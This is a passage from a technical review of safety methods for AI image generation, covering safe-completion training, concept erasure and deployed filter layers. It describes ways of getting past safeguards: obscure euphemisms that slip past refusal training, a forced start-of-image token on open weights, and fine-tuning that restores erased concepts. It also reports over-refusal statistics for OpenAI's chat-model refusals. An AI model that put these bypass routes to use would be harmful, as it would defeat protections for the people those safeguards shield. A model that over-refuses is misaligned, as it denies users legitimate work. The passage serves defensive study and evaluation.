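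### Safe completion

When a model can only comply or refuse, its response depends on how it classifies the user's intent, and small changes in wording can change that classification. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. Given two prompts for the same technical details about setting off a fireworks material from a distance, o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

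Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, shifts the training from the user's intent to the content of the answer. It has two stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a risky prompt together with the content rules for that topic, and the model consults the rules and writes an answer. A second model judges the answers and discards the unsafe ones. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them. The examples teach three kinds of response: a full answer if the request is harmless, a general answer without the dangerous details if the topic is restricted, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives if no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

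The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. One reward model scores each answer for safety, s, and another scores it for helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The final reward is

r = h × s

Here is how that might work for a request about something dangerous, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
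|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General answer with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. A bare refusal is safe but scores very low, so training encourages the model to offer something useful that is still safe.

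To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on openly malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers were also more helpful. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's rules, judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

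All of these tests used written answers, but a model that gives safe written answers may still produce unsafe pictures. Lee and colleagues found image-output tasks less safe than text-output tasks in nearly every native model they tested.

### What does it mean to redirect a picture?

OpenAI had already loosened its image policy before it published this method. When ChatGPT gained native image generation in March 2025, OpenAI's head of model behavior wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" toward preventing real-world harm.

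A year later, OpenAI extended safe completion to its image products. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the thinking mode is trained to turn adversarial requests into safe ones, and 6.7% of its test pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% without thinking. The card doesn't explain how OpenAI trained it.

The three kinds of response carry over to pictures fairly easily. The model can draw what the user asked for, draw a safer version, or decline in words and suggest something else. If a user asks for a graphic battlefield wound for a history poster, a safer version might show a bandaged soldier in a field hospital.

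Leaving something out is harder in a picture, though. In a written answer, the model can skip the dangerous step and tell the reader so. In a picture, something has to fill the space, and the user may not notice the substitution unless the accompanying text mentions it. DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting had the same problem when it replaced Kim Jong-un with "a political leader". That substitution came from written instructions, whereas safe completion trains the model to make substitutions.

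What the reward models score also matters. In OpenAI's text experiments, they scored the answer the user would read. For a picture, a developer could score either the finished image or the description the language model writes for the image generator. Scoring the description takes less compute, but it has the same weakness as DALL·E 3's text filters, because a harmless description can still lead to a forbidden picture. The card for Images 2.0 doesn't specify whether OpenAI scores the image, the description, or both.

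### A forbidden picture under another name

Aerni and colleagues asked whether a model trained to refuse a forbidden picture under its ordinary name would also refuse it under a name the developer has never heard of. They had in mind code words that online forums use for harmful material and that a model may have learned from its training data.

To find out, they first taught Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten Google results. They used 50 photographs of feet, mixed with 32 ordinary training examples per photograph so that the model would keep its other abilities. Then they gave it the refusal training described above, which covered feet but not the rare phrase.

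They trained three models this way, each with a different random seed. The test used two plain requests for feet and two with the rare phrase, each repeated 512 times, and a standard set of harmless prompts.

| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Feet, in plain words | 89% |
| Feet, under the rare name | 24% |
| Harmless subjects | 0% |

The researchers also bypassed the model's decision about whether to draw by inserting the start-of-image token themselves. The models still produced recognizable feet, and the refusal training had not reduced their ability to do so. The researchers assumed that users would reach the model only through an interface that doesn't let them insert this token. The result still shows that the refusal acts between the request and the first image token, and that once image generation starts, the model draws much as it did before the training.

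Users run open-weight models on their own computers, so anyone can insert the token. This kind of refusal training therefore offers little protection once a developer has published the weights.

### Can a model draw something that it can't describe?

Aerni and colleagues attribute the result to "modal aphasia", their term for when a model can draw something accurately but can't describe it in words. If Janus-Pro learned the link between "secondary balance units" and feet only for drawing, it may be unable to use that link when it decides in text whether to refuse.

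For their first evidence, they had ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-5, draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, describe them in words. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, wrote a checklist for each poster and graded both versions, and the researchers verified the results by hand. The descriptions failed 45% of the checks and the drawings about 6%. For *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, the description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape and Malfoy, none of whom is on the poster.

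The checklists were somewhat unfair to the descriptions. The researchers based entries such as "Snape should not be present" on details invented in either version, and nearly all of the inventions came from the descriptions. But the gap remains without these entries. In one round of grading, the descriptions failed 43 of the 122 remaining checks and the drawings failed 6.

A bigger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether one model did both jobs. If ChatGPT passed the drawing to a separate image model, the gap would be unsurprising, since two models can memorize different things. Aerni and colleagues think the two at least share an internal representation, because ChatGPT can edit a picture accurately over several messages. The finding is also limited to posters that ChatGPT had memorized well, and the researchers left out Google's and xAI's models because these couldn't reproduce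 the posters at all.

For these reasons, the experiments on open-weight models are more informative. In one, researchers made 600 portraits of fictional people, gave each person a name, and trained Janus-Pro and Harmon to draw the right face for each name. They updated only the language model at the core of each system, so anything the system learned had to be stored there. Both models drew the faces accurately. The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about each person's eye color, hair color, hairstyle and accessories. The models did about a third as well as they had in the drawings, barely better than guessing.

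The other experiment tested whether the models had memorized whole pictures. It used 840 images of simple shapes, with a made-up word for each shape, position, background color and background pattern. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the combinations and tested them on the rest. The models drew the new combinations well, so they had learned how to draw what each word stood for. But they did badly when asked what the words meant. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, yet answered questions about the position words less accurately than random guessing would.

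Modal aphasia could undermine data filters as well. A developer who removes nude pictures by searching their captions will miss the ones whose captions don't mention nudity, and the model can then learn to draw nudity from those.

### How far does the result carry?

The experiments are good evidence that modal aphasia exists in these models, but weaker evidence that it caused the missed refusals. Aerni and colleagues don't report asking the refusal-trained models what "secondary balance units" means, so the explanation relies on the other experiments. A simpler explanation may be that the refusal training never covered the phrase, since a text-only model might also comply with an obscure euphemism for that reason. One way to separate the two explanations would be to teach a second model the phrase in text as well as in pictures and see whether it refuses more often.

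The three training runs behind the 24% average also differed widely. Two of the models never refused the rare name, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. In that run, the refusal mostly carried over to a phrase that the refusal training had never mentioned. The researchers point out that a developer who doesn't know the phrase cannot check which kind of model the training has produced.

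It is hard to say what this means for a commercial system, because Janus-Pro has only 7 billion parameters and the training set was just 110 copies of one canned refusal. Companies presumably use far more varied examples, though they don't publish them. The training method may also matter. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three text models to refuse, using plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies the decision, and preference optimization, which trains on better and worse answers. Training on reasoning consistently changed how the models computed a refusal internally, but no method made refusals both robust and easy to correct without some loss of general ability. OpenAI's safe completion also trains on reasoning about the rules, so results from plain fine-tuning may be a poor guide to it.

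Larger models may not have the same gap. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that models answered many test items correctly only in text or only in pictures. This mismatch was larger in more able models up to a point, then smaller in the strongest ones. If the same is true of refusals, the problem could be smaller in today's leading systems than tests on a small model suggest.

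Other research suggests that the gap is real but partial. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) taught models 56 new concepts. When the models learned a concept by drawing it, they gained 36% of the understanding that direct training would have given them. They could often pick the concept's name from four options, with up to 90% accuracy, but without the options even the best model produced the name only about a quarter of the time. The study doesn't test whether that kind of recognition would be enough to trigger a refusal. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that language and visual understanding help a model to draw, while learning to draw does little to improve either, with large differences between concepts.

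### Drawing first, then answering

As a remedy, Aerni and colleagues propose letting a model visualize a concept as part of its reasoning. Current models are good at drawing and understanding pictures, so a model could draw the concept, look at the result and describe what it sees instead of working from memory. The researchers tried a simple version by telling ChatGPT to visualize each poster before describing it. That didn't fix the descriptions, which isn't surprising, since ChatGPT couldn't generate images during its reasoning.

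A year later, in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026), Li, Hong and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI taught three actual native models 350 invented facts through pictures alone. One training prompt asked for the jersey of a fictional player called Arvenbrock, and only the picture showed that his number was 10. The researchers then asked the models to give the number in text.

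They also gave the models extra training on half of the facts. In the training examples, the model drew a picture partway through its answer, described what the picture showed and used that to reply. The last two columns below give results for the facts left out of this training.

| Model | Correct in pictures | Correct in text | In text, after extra training | Drawing first, after extra training |
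|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

Random guessing would get about 16%, so only SenseNova-U1 did better than chance in text before the extra training. It drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly but could not state any of them.

The extra training helped all three models, and drawing first helped them further. Even after the extra training, none of them got any text answers right for jersey numbers, but drawing first raised their accuracy to 4%, 36% and 20%.

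To test whether the pictures in the extra examples mattered, Li and colleagues also trained GLM-Omni on the same examples without correcting its image tokens, so it learned only from the text. Its average fell from 26.9% to 13.7%. For this model at least, the benefit came largely from training on pictures and text together.

A model could apply this to safety by privately sketching a suspicious request and examining the sketch before deciding whether to refuse. That might catch "secondary balance units", because the sketch would show feet. But drawing an extra picture would require more computation, and the system would have to create the forbidden image internally before rejecting it. Li and colleagues tested only facts, and even drawing first left most of their questions unanswered.

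Refusal training works in the opposite direction, from text to pictures, where the gap may be just as wide. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), Gao, Yang and colleagues edited facts in the text side of three native models, such as changing the color of apples to blue, and then asked the models to draw the subject without mentioning the change. In the test with the highest success rate for images, the edit worked for 76.3% of the facts in text but showed up in only 18.5% of the images. All three models pass the language model's output to a diffusion component, and the researchers found that the edit often had too weak an effect on that component to change the image.

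Having the model write out the edited fact before drawing helped. For one model, Ovis-U1, the share of correct pictures rose from 9.7% to 28.3%. A system that reasons in text before it draws might similarly carry a content rule into the picture, but a small edit to a fact is quite different from full refusal training.

### Training on the pictures themselves

A more direct approach is to make the training depend on what the picture shows. Several recent projects do this, but most use a different kind of generator or have a purpose other than refusal.

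Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, work with standalone diffusion models and similar generators. They leave the generator unchanged and train a small network to steer it. At intervals, the system estimates how the half-finished picture will turn out and how unsafe it will be, and the small network decides how strongly to push the result away from unsafe content. Part of its reward comes from the finished picture:

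r = λₐA − λᵤU + λᵥS

A is a score for visual quality, U measures unsafe content, S measures how well the picture fits the prompt, and the λ values set the weight of each. Like OpenAI's reward for text, this reward balances usefulness against safety. But it adds the scores where OpenAI multiplies them, so high scores for quality and prompt fit could in principle offset some unsafe content if the weights allowed it. Han and Lee report that their method produces safer pictures than earlier methods on both standard and adversarial prompts, with no loss of quality.

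In a native model, the part that understands pictures could also score them. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) uses a model's own understanding to reward pictures that match their prompts, and reports a 43.3% improvement on a difficult test of accuracy. A developer could try using the same method to reward pictures that follow content rules. The reward would be only as good as the model's ability to recognize violations, but it would depend on the picture rather than on what the user called it.

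*SafeEditor* (2025) trains a native model to inspect a finished picture from any text-to-image generator and edit out the unsafe parts over several rounds, instead of blocking it. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) addresses how to label the data for such training. Its 195,000 sets of examples have separate safety labels for text and images, so they can represent an innocent phrase paired with an unsafe picture. A single label for each pair would hide this mismatch, which is what let the rare phrase through. However, ShieldCLIP trains the encoders that other models use and doesn't teach a native model when to refuse.

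*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) uses matched harmful and safe pictures to alter the list of codes from which a native model builds its images. The aim is to make the model produce safe pictures even for innocent requests that used to produce nudity, such as one for a painting of a gorgeous woman, whether or not it would have refused them.

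## Can an unwanted concept be removed from the image generator itself?

Filters and refusal training leave an image generator able to draw forbidden pictures, as Janus-Pro's drawings of feet showed. Concept erasure tries to remove that ability, so that even a direct request for nudity, a company logo or a painter's style fails. Ideally, all other pictures stay the same.

Researchers have had some success removing unwanted concepts from open-weight autoregressive models, mostly one concept at a time. Logos have been easy to remove and bloody scenes much harder. Some methods also badly damage unrelated pictures.

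### How erasure works in diffusion models

In older diffusion models, the prompt shapes the picture through cross-attention layers, which compare each region of the half-finished picture with each word of the prompt and mix in information from the words that match best. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, examined which part of this process carries the meaning in FLUX, a newer diffusion model with a related design. Swapping the "value" vectors, which hold the information each word contributes, turned a cat into a dog, but swapping the "key" vectors, which help determine where that information goes, changed little. This gives developers a small, well-defined part of the network to edit.

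Another method, ESD, changes the model's noise estimates. It keeps a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, which estimates the noise twice, once with a prompt such as "nudity" and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates is what the word adds to the picture. ESD then trains the edited model to match, when given the word, the empty-prompt estimate minus a multiple of that difference, so the word now pushes the picture away from nudity. Because each estimate covers the whole picture, each correction can affect the whole picture.

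### Why it doesn't transfer directly

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EAR*, applied ESD to randomly chosen patches of Janus-Pro's pictures. This made parts of the pictures incoherent and failed to remove the concept. For instance, erasing "nudity" had no effect when the prompt contained the word "naked".

They trace the failure to the design of Janus-Pro, which has no separate text encoder feeding the prompt into cross-attention layers. One language model interprets the prompt and picks the image tokens, so the weights a developer needs to change also handle language. That model connects a concept with many phrases, and suppressing one can leave the others working. It also picks image tokens in sequence. Correcting one token directly changes only a small patch of the image, but all the later tokens depend on it.

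*Closing the Safety Gap* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in Infinity, an open-weight model that, like VAR, works from coarse to fine. Small errors at the coarse scales carried over into the finer ones and built up until the picture collapsed. In a diffusion model, the denoising steps are fairly independent of each other, so a method can correct them one at a time.

One solution is to train the edited model on the prompt with the unwanted concept, together with the coarse tokens that the original model chose for a harmless version of the prompt. The edited model builds on those tokens instead of its own, so its earlier errors don't interfere and it only has to learn a new response to the unwanted word. The training also skips tokens that are already nearly right.

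Most of these papers measure damage to other pictures with FID, a statistical distance between generated pictures and a reference set. Lower is better, but the values depend on the test set, so they can't be compared between papers. On the smaller, 2-billion-parameter version of Infinity, a nudity detector found 158 sensitive body parts before the edit and 5 after it, while FID rose only from 31.1 to 32.8. But the edit removed more than nudity, since the detector also found about half as many ordinary body parts, such as feet (57 instead of 112).

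The obstacles also differ between models. Infinity, for example, has cross-attention layers. Zhou and colleagues point out that autoregressive generators still take in text through some form of attention, and they use this to apply a single method to both diffusion and autoregressive models.

### Retraining on image tokens

Fan and colleagues designed their own method, also called EAR, for models like Janus-Pro. It starts with pairs of prompts, one containing the concept and one replacing it with something else. Several language models write the pairs, and Janus-Pro generates an image from each prompt. A classifier then discards any pair whose first image lacks the concept or whose second image contains it. For nudity, the researchers used an existing dataset without this check.

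A frozen copy of Janus-Pro processes both prompts. Training then moves the edited copy's response to the first prompt toward the frozen copy's response to the second. Many patches in a picture of a church are unrelated to the church, and changing them would only do harm. EAR therefore adds up the training error over a run of neighboring tokens and ignores the whole run if the total is below a threshold. The best run length was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style.

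| Concept erased from Janus-Pro 7B | Pictures showing it, before → after | FID on ordinary captions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.7% → 24.8% | 25.4 → 50.4 |
| Churches | 100% → 11% | 25.4 → 29.6 |
| Van Gogh's style | 100% → 8% | 25.4 → 32.3 |

Nudity gave the worst results on both measures. About a quarter of the test prompts still produced it, and FID on ordinary captions doubled. When Shakibania and colleagues tested the published nudity version on a different set of pictures, FID rose from 12.4 to 31.6. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, tried EAR on the 8-billion-parameter version of Infinity. FID more than tripled, from 29.3 to 95.0, while detections of nudity fell only from 211 to 163. That test is less fair to EAR, since Infinity builds pictures differently from Janus-Pro.

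The success figures may also overstate how much the edit erased. For many nudity prompts, Janus-Pro drew almost the same picture before and after the edit, a blue sky above a dark silhouette. Fan and colleagues suspect the model falls back on this picture when a prompt confuses it, so some of the clean pictures in such a test may be due to confusion instead of erasure.

Shakibania and colleagues blame part of EAR's damage on its training targets. EAR compares predictions from two separately generated pictures, one with the concept and one without. After a few hundred tokens, the two pictures may show quite different scenes, and the difference between the predictions then reflects much more than the concept.

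Their own method, Obliviate, makes both predictions for the same unfinished picture. To erase the Coca-Cola logo, a frozen copy of the model first draws a picture containing the logo. It then goes through that picture token by token and predicts each token twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The target scores for the token at position k are

z_target(k) = z(x₍<k₎, ∅) − η · [z(x₍<k₎, c) − z(x₍<k₎, ∅)]

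- x₍<k₎ stands for the image tokens before position k.
- c is the prompt that names the concept, and ∅ is the empty prompt.
- z is the frozen copy's list of scores, with one score for each code that could come next.
- The part in square brackets is how much the prompt raises or lowers each score.
- η sets how strongly the target pushes in the opposite direction.

Suppose a code for a patch of red label scores 3 with the prompt and 1 without it, while a code for a patch of table scores 2 either way. With η = 2, the target score for the label is 1 − 2 × (3 − 1) = −3, and the table's stays at 2. Given the prompt, the frozen copy would pick the label nearly three times as often as the table, but a model that matched the target scores would pick the table about 150 times as often as the label.

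A standard function, softmax, converts the target scores into probabilities, p_target. Training then minimizes the loss

L = (1/N) · Σₖ D( p_target(k) ‖ p_edited(k) )

N is the number of tokens in the picture, and the sum runs over all of them, so every token contributes to each update. p_edited(k) is the edited model's set of probabilities for position k, given the concept prompt and the same earlier tokens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they match.

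Many codes look nearly alike, so training toward a single correct code for each position can disturb parts of the picture unrelated to the concept. On Liquid, this approach raised FID from 14.2 to 23.2, while using a full set of probabilities as the target raised it only to 15.4.

Obliviate was tested on Liquid, Janus-Pro and Emu3-Gen, the image-generating version of Emu3. The table shows the share of pictures in which an automatic detector found the concept, before and after the edit. The FID scores are for the edit that removed explicit content.

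| Model | Explicit content | Bloody content | Coca-Cola logo | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 45.8% → 3.7% | 87.7% → 39.1% | 94.6% → 5.2% | 14.2 → 15.4 |
| Emu3-Gen | 45.9% → 5.0% | 86.9% → 56.8% | 98.7% → 4.1% | 12.1 → 15.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 62.1% → 18.1% | 94.7% → 77.8% | 87.8% → 0.2% | 12.4 → 12.3 |

Obliviate did much less damage to Janus-Pro than EAR did and also removed more explicit content. The logo almost disappeared from all three models, but bloody content did not, and Janus-Pro still drew it for more than three quarters of the test prompts. This may be because a logo always looks much the same, while blood and gore can take many forms.

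The wording of c also matters. For explicit content, a long prompt covering many related ideas worked best. On Emu3-Gen, it reduced the average detection rate to 4.8%, compared with 27.8% for a short prompt. For the logo, a short prompt worked better. On Liquid, "Coca-Cola logo" left a detection rate of 5.2%, while a detailed description of white script on a red background left 54.5%. A developer would have to find the right wording for each concept by trial and error.

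Content rules cover many concepts, and Obliviate works less well as more concepts are erased. In a preliminary test, Shakibania and colleagues erased up to five kinds of object from Janus-Pro by merging separate edits. The detector never found the erased objects when one or two kinds were erased, but the average detection rate was 12% with three kinds, 25% with four and 48% with five. The model's score on a test of composing scenes from several parts also fell from 79 to about 75.

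### Learning from pairs of pictures

EAR and Obliviate derive their targets from the frozen model's predictions. *VCE* (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025) instead trains on pairs of finished pictures, one with the concept and one without. It uses LlamaGen, an open-weight autoregressive generator.

The first attempt was to train the model to respond to unsafe prompts with safe pictures. A prompt that mentioned an erased artist could then produce a meaningless image, whatever else it asked for, because the training had suppressed both the artist's style and harmless subjects associated with the name, such as starry nights and portraits for Van Gogh.

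To isolate the unwanted concept, VCE has LlamaGen generate many pictures of it. A multimodal language model describes everything in each picture, identifies the unsafe elements and writes a new caption without them. LlamaGen then generates a second picture from the new caption, producing a matched pair, such as a starry night in Van Gogh's style and a plain starry night.

VCE trains on these pairs with a version of direct preference optimization, a method from language models. It raises the probability of the safe picture and lowers that of the unsafe one, both relative to the original model. The standard version adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a picture. This made training unstable, so Han and colleagues use the average per token. They also delete random words from the prompt. This makes the model rely more on the visible difference between the pictures, so the erasure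 is more likely to cover synonyms.

On the 4,703 prompts from *Safe Latent Diffusion*, VCE reduced the number of nude body parts that a detector found from 269 to 46. An adapted diffusion method reduced it to 47, but 34 of those were female breasts, compared with 5 of VCE's 46.

Erasure affected unrelated pictures unevenly. The researchers erased five kinds of object from separate copies of the model and used a classifier to label the pictures each copy generated.

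| Erased object | Still recognized when requested | Other four objects recognized correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 4.7% | 97.5% |
| Cat | 15.0% | 93.2% |
| Deer | 22.2% | 97.4% |
| Dog | 19.8% | 63.8% |
| Horse | 11.1% | 62.0% |

Erasing dogs or horses spoiled over a third of the pictures of other things. Similarity between animals can't be the whole explanation, because erasing cats or deer did little harm. A developer would probably have to test each edit to find out what else it removed.

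### Steering the model while it draws

Retraining changes the generator permanently. *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the model's token probabilities during generation and leaves its weights unchanged. It is designed for Infinity, an image generator whose coarsest scale is a single token for the whole picture.

At selected scales, the program runs the model two extra times, once with the unsafe concept as the prompt and once with a safe counterpart. It then shifts the scores for the next tokens toward the safe result and away from the unsafe one. This is difficult at coarse scales because each token covers a large area, which might include both a naked body and the beach behind it.

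ScaleErasure limits the damage by changing as little as possible. It skips the first two scales, which set the overall layout, and the last few, which only refine details. In the remaining scales, it uses Infinity's cross-attention to find the tokens most related to the unsafe concept. Infinity represents each token as a string of bits, and ScaleErasure changes only some of the bits in the tokens it finds.

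With 931 sexual prompts on the 2-billion-parameter Infinity model, this reduced the number of nude body parts detected from 1,042 to 182, although about 10% of the pictures still failed the test. Generation took 9% longer, at 2.54 seconds per picture instead of 2.33. Ordinary pictures matched their captions about as well as before.

The correction had to be applied to the right tokens. Applying it to every token at the selected scales removed more nudity, but did so by ruining the pictures. The share of failed pictures fell from 10.0% to 3.7%, while FID rose from 2.9 to 73.1.

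Jiang and colleagues also located where concepts arise in models of this kind. They found nearly 95% of the signals they targeted in the first two scales, the coarse ones that ScaleErasure avoids in order to preserve the layout. They tried two ways of using this map on the 8-billion-parameter Infinity. Swapping in a neutral prompt at the chosen positions during generation cut nudity detections from 211 to 55 but raised FID from 29.3 to 52.4. Retraining at those positions left 75 detections but did much less damage to ordinary pictures in this test, with FID almost unchanged at 29.9.

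An advantage of steering is that developers can turn it off or adjust it for each application. Wang and colleagues present this reversibility as a safety benefit because it limits the harm from overly strict filtering. But steering also needs tuning, and they used different thresholds for nudity, Pikachu and SpongeBob.

### What happens when anyone can download the weights?

A company that runs its own generator can combine erasure with filters and refusals. Once it publishes the weights, it loses control over most of these safeguards. Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion, for example, can leave out its image checker, as *Safe Latent Diffusion* did. Users can also leave out a steering method such as ScaleErasure, because it is extra code that runs alongside the model.

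Erasure by retraining, in contrast, changes the weights, so everyone who downloads the edited model gets it. Shakibania and colleagues consider it much harder to get around than steering, and they say that FLUX.2, a recent diffusion release, already reflects this kind of work. But the developer has to do it before releasing the model. The original versions of Janus-Pro, Liquid, Emu3 and Infinity are already public, so anyone who prefers them can still use them instead of an edited copy.

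Further training can also bring an erased concept back, and people often train open-weight models further to teach them a new style or subject. The evidence so far comes from diffusion models. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) used an erasure method called MACE to remove ten celebrities from a model. After further training on only 50 examples, the celebrities reappeared at a rate of 16%, and the rate rose with more examples. Erased concepts can also return when the prompt doesn't mention them. In one case, MACE had erased cars from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but after further training, the model produced cars in response to the prompt "A photo of an airplane".

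An erased concept can also return without further training. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing erasure methods and got the edited models to draw erased concepts again without changing their weights.

There seems to be no published test of whether erasure survives further training in autoregressive generators. The edits may be just as fragile there, because they are made with little training. EAR trains for only 50 steps, and Obliviate trains a low-rank adapter, a compact set of adjustments to the existing weights. A similar amount of further training might undo them. A native model also uses the same weights for language and pictures, which might make an erased concept easier or harder to recover.

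In 2024, Meta released Chameleon's weights without image output, so the public version accepted images but replied only in text. This meant Meta didn't have to choose which concepts to erase, but the public version couldn't generate harmless images either.

Within weeks, an outside project called Anole restored image generation by training a small part of the released model on a modest set of pictures. Meta had released Chameleon without image output, but the published weights still contained much of what the model had learned about pictures.

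## What safeguards do deployed native systems use, and what does each layer catch?

OpenAI and Google kept their separate filters when they moved image generation into multimodal models. A request to ChatGPT or Gemini still goes through them, as it did with DALL·E 3. The main difference is that the model between the filters now has its own safety training.

OpenAI has published test results that partly separate the effect of this training from that of the filters. In these tests, the filters stop most of the forbidden pictures that the generator produces. Training can greatly reduce how many it produces, but the number that reach users has not always fallen.

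### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's March 2025 addendum describes three checks on GPT-4o's image generator. The chat model could refuse to call the image tool. If it called the tool, text and image classifiers could block the prompt. After the image was generated, classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" could block the image before the user saw it. OpenAI set stricter limits for users it believed to be under 18.

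The monitor is a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content rules. DALL·E 3's classifier for racy images could only score one kind of content. A model that reasons about rules can cover many kinds and allow for exceptions, so the advances behind native image generation have improved the filters too.

OpenAI needed a more capable filter because its rules had become less absolute. It had tried to prevent DALL·E from making any picture of a public figure, but it allowed GPT-4o to depict adult public figures, though not, for example, in erotic pictures. Recognizing a face is enough to enforce the old rule, but the new one also requires judging what the picture shows. Similarly, users could generate hateful symbols in an educational or critical context, provided the picture didn't clearly endorse extremism.

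The same basic arrangement appears in the cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, with changes at each step.

| Step | GPT-4o, March 2025 | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request reaches the image system | The chat model can refuse | Safety classifiers can refuse | Checks based on a language model can refuse |
| Text and pictures going in | Classifiers | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor, with prompt and uploaded pictures analyzed together |
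| Finished picture | Reasoning monitor and child-abuse classifiers | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor |
| Trained behavior that the card describes | Chat model's refusals | Safe completion in thinking mode | None specific to images |

By April 2026, OpenAI was using the reasoning monitor on inputs as well as outputs. OpenAI's September card adds combined analysis of prompts and uploaded images, because an edit can be harmful even if the instruction and the image each look harmless. The card also says the monitor reasons about the intent behind a prompt.

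Neither of the 2026 cards lists the chat model's refusals as a separate layer. The language model that checks requests in Images 2.5 could be the chat model or a different one. None of the three lists includes prompt rewriting, although safe completion does a similar job.

### Google's layers

Google also combines training with filters. For Gemini 3 Pro Image, released in November 2025, Google DeepMind lists six kinds of mitigation:

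- dataset filtering
- conditional pre-training, which usually means labeling training examples so that the model learns to tell wanted material from unwanted
- supervised fine-tuning
- reinforcement learning from human and "critic" feedback
- safety policies and desiderata, meaning descriptions of the behavior Google wants
- product-level measures "such as safety filtering"

The first four safeguards act on the model during training, and the last acts on the product around it. Google DeepMind gave the same list for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image in February 2026 and for a cheaper model in June, in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026). Its product page for the February model, also called Nano Banana 2, adds that the company labels its data as well as filtering it, and tests for child safety.

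These cards are much less specific than OpenAI's. They don't explain whether the safety filters examine the prompt, the image or both, or whether the fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse image requests. Google describes several rounds of testing, including attacks by specialist teams and checks by evaluators outside the development team, but gives no results for the safety of the images.

The cards refer readers to the underlying language models for more detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers the model beneath Nano Banana 2, reports "text to text" and "image to text" safety results, both for written replies. Experiments on Janus-Pro and other open-weight models suggest that the safety of a model's written replies is weak evidence that the images it generates will be safe.

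Google uses filters for video as well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes "advanced production filters" around a native model that makes and edits video. The card lists these filters under "post-training mitigations", so a safeguard with that label isn't necessarily something the model learned. Google also withheld the model's ability to change what people say in a video while it worked out how to release that ability safely.

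Google has since introduced a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1, whose card is dated October 6, 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index. Google began switching its Pics image app to that model on November 16, according to *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026).

### What did the chat model's refusals add?

The March 2025 addendum is the only one of OpenAI's three cards that measures both what the chat model's trained refusals catch and how often they block acceptable requests. OpenAI tested the same three sets of requests with the filters alone and then with the refusals added.

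For the first set, outside testers tried to get around the safeguards using any tactic they liked, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. The second set was thousands of artificial conversations generated from the content rules, some of which included uploaded pictures. The third used written prompts based on realistic situations.

OpenAI reports the share of results that were not unsafe and the share that were not over-refusals. The table below instead shows the share that were unsafe and the share that were over-refusals.

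| Test set | Unsafe results: filters → filters and refusals | Over-refusal: filters → filters and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Artificial conversations | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

On the human testers' conversations, the chat model prevented about a third of the unsafe results that the filters would have let through, but the over-refusal rate more than doubled. If both rates refer to the same number of requests, the system wrongly refused about five additional legitimate requests for each unsafe result it prevented on these conversations, and about twelve on the artificial ones.

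The chat model may have refused most of the forbidden requests on its own, even though its added contribution in the table is small. It acts first in the real product, but the comparison adds it last, so the figures include only the requests it caught that the filters would have missed.

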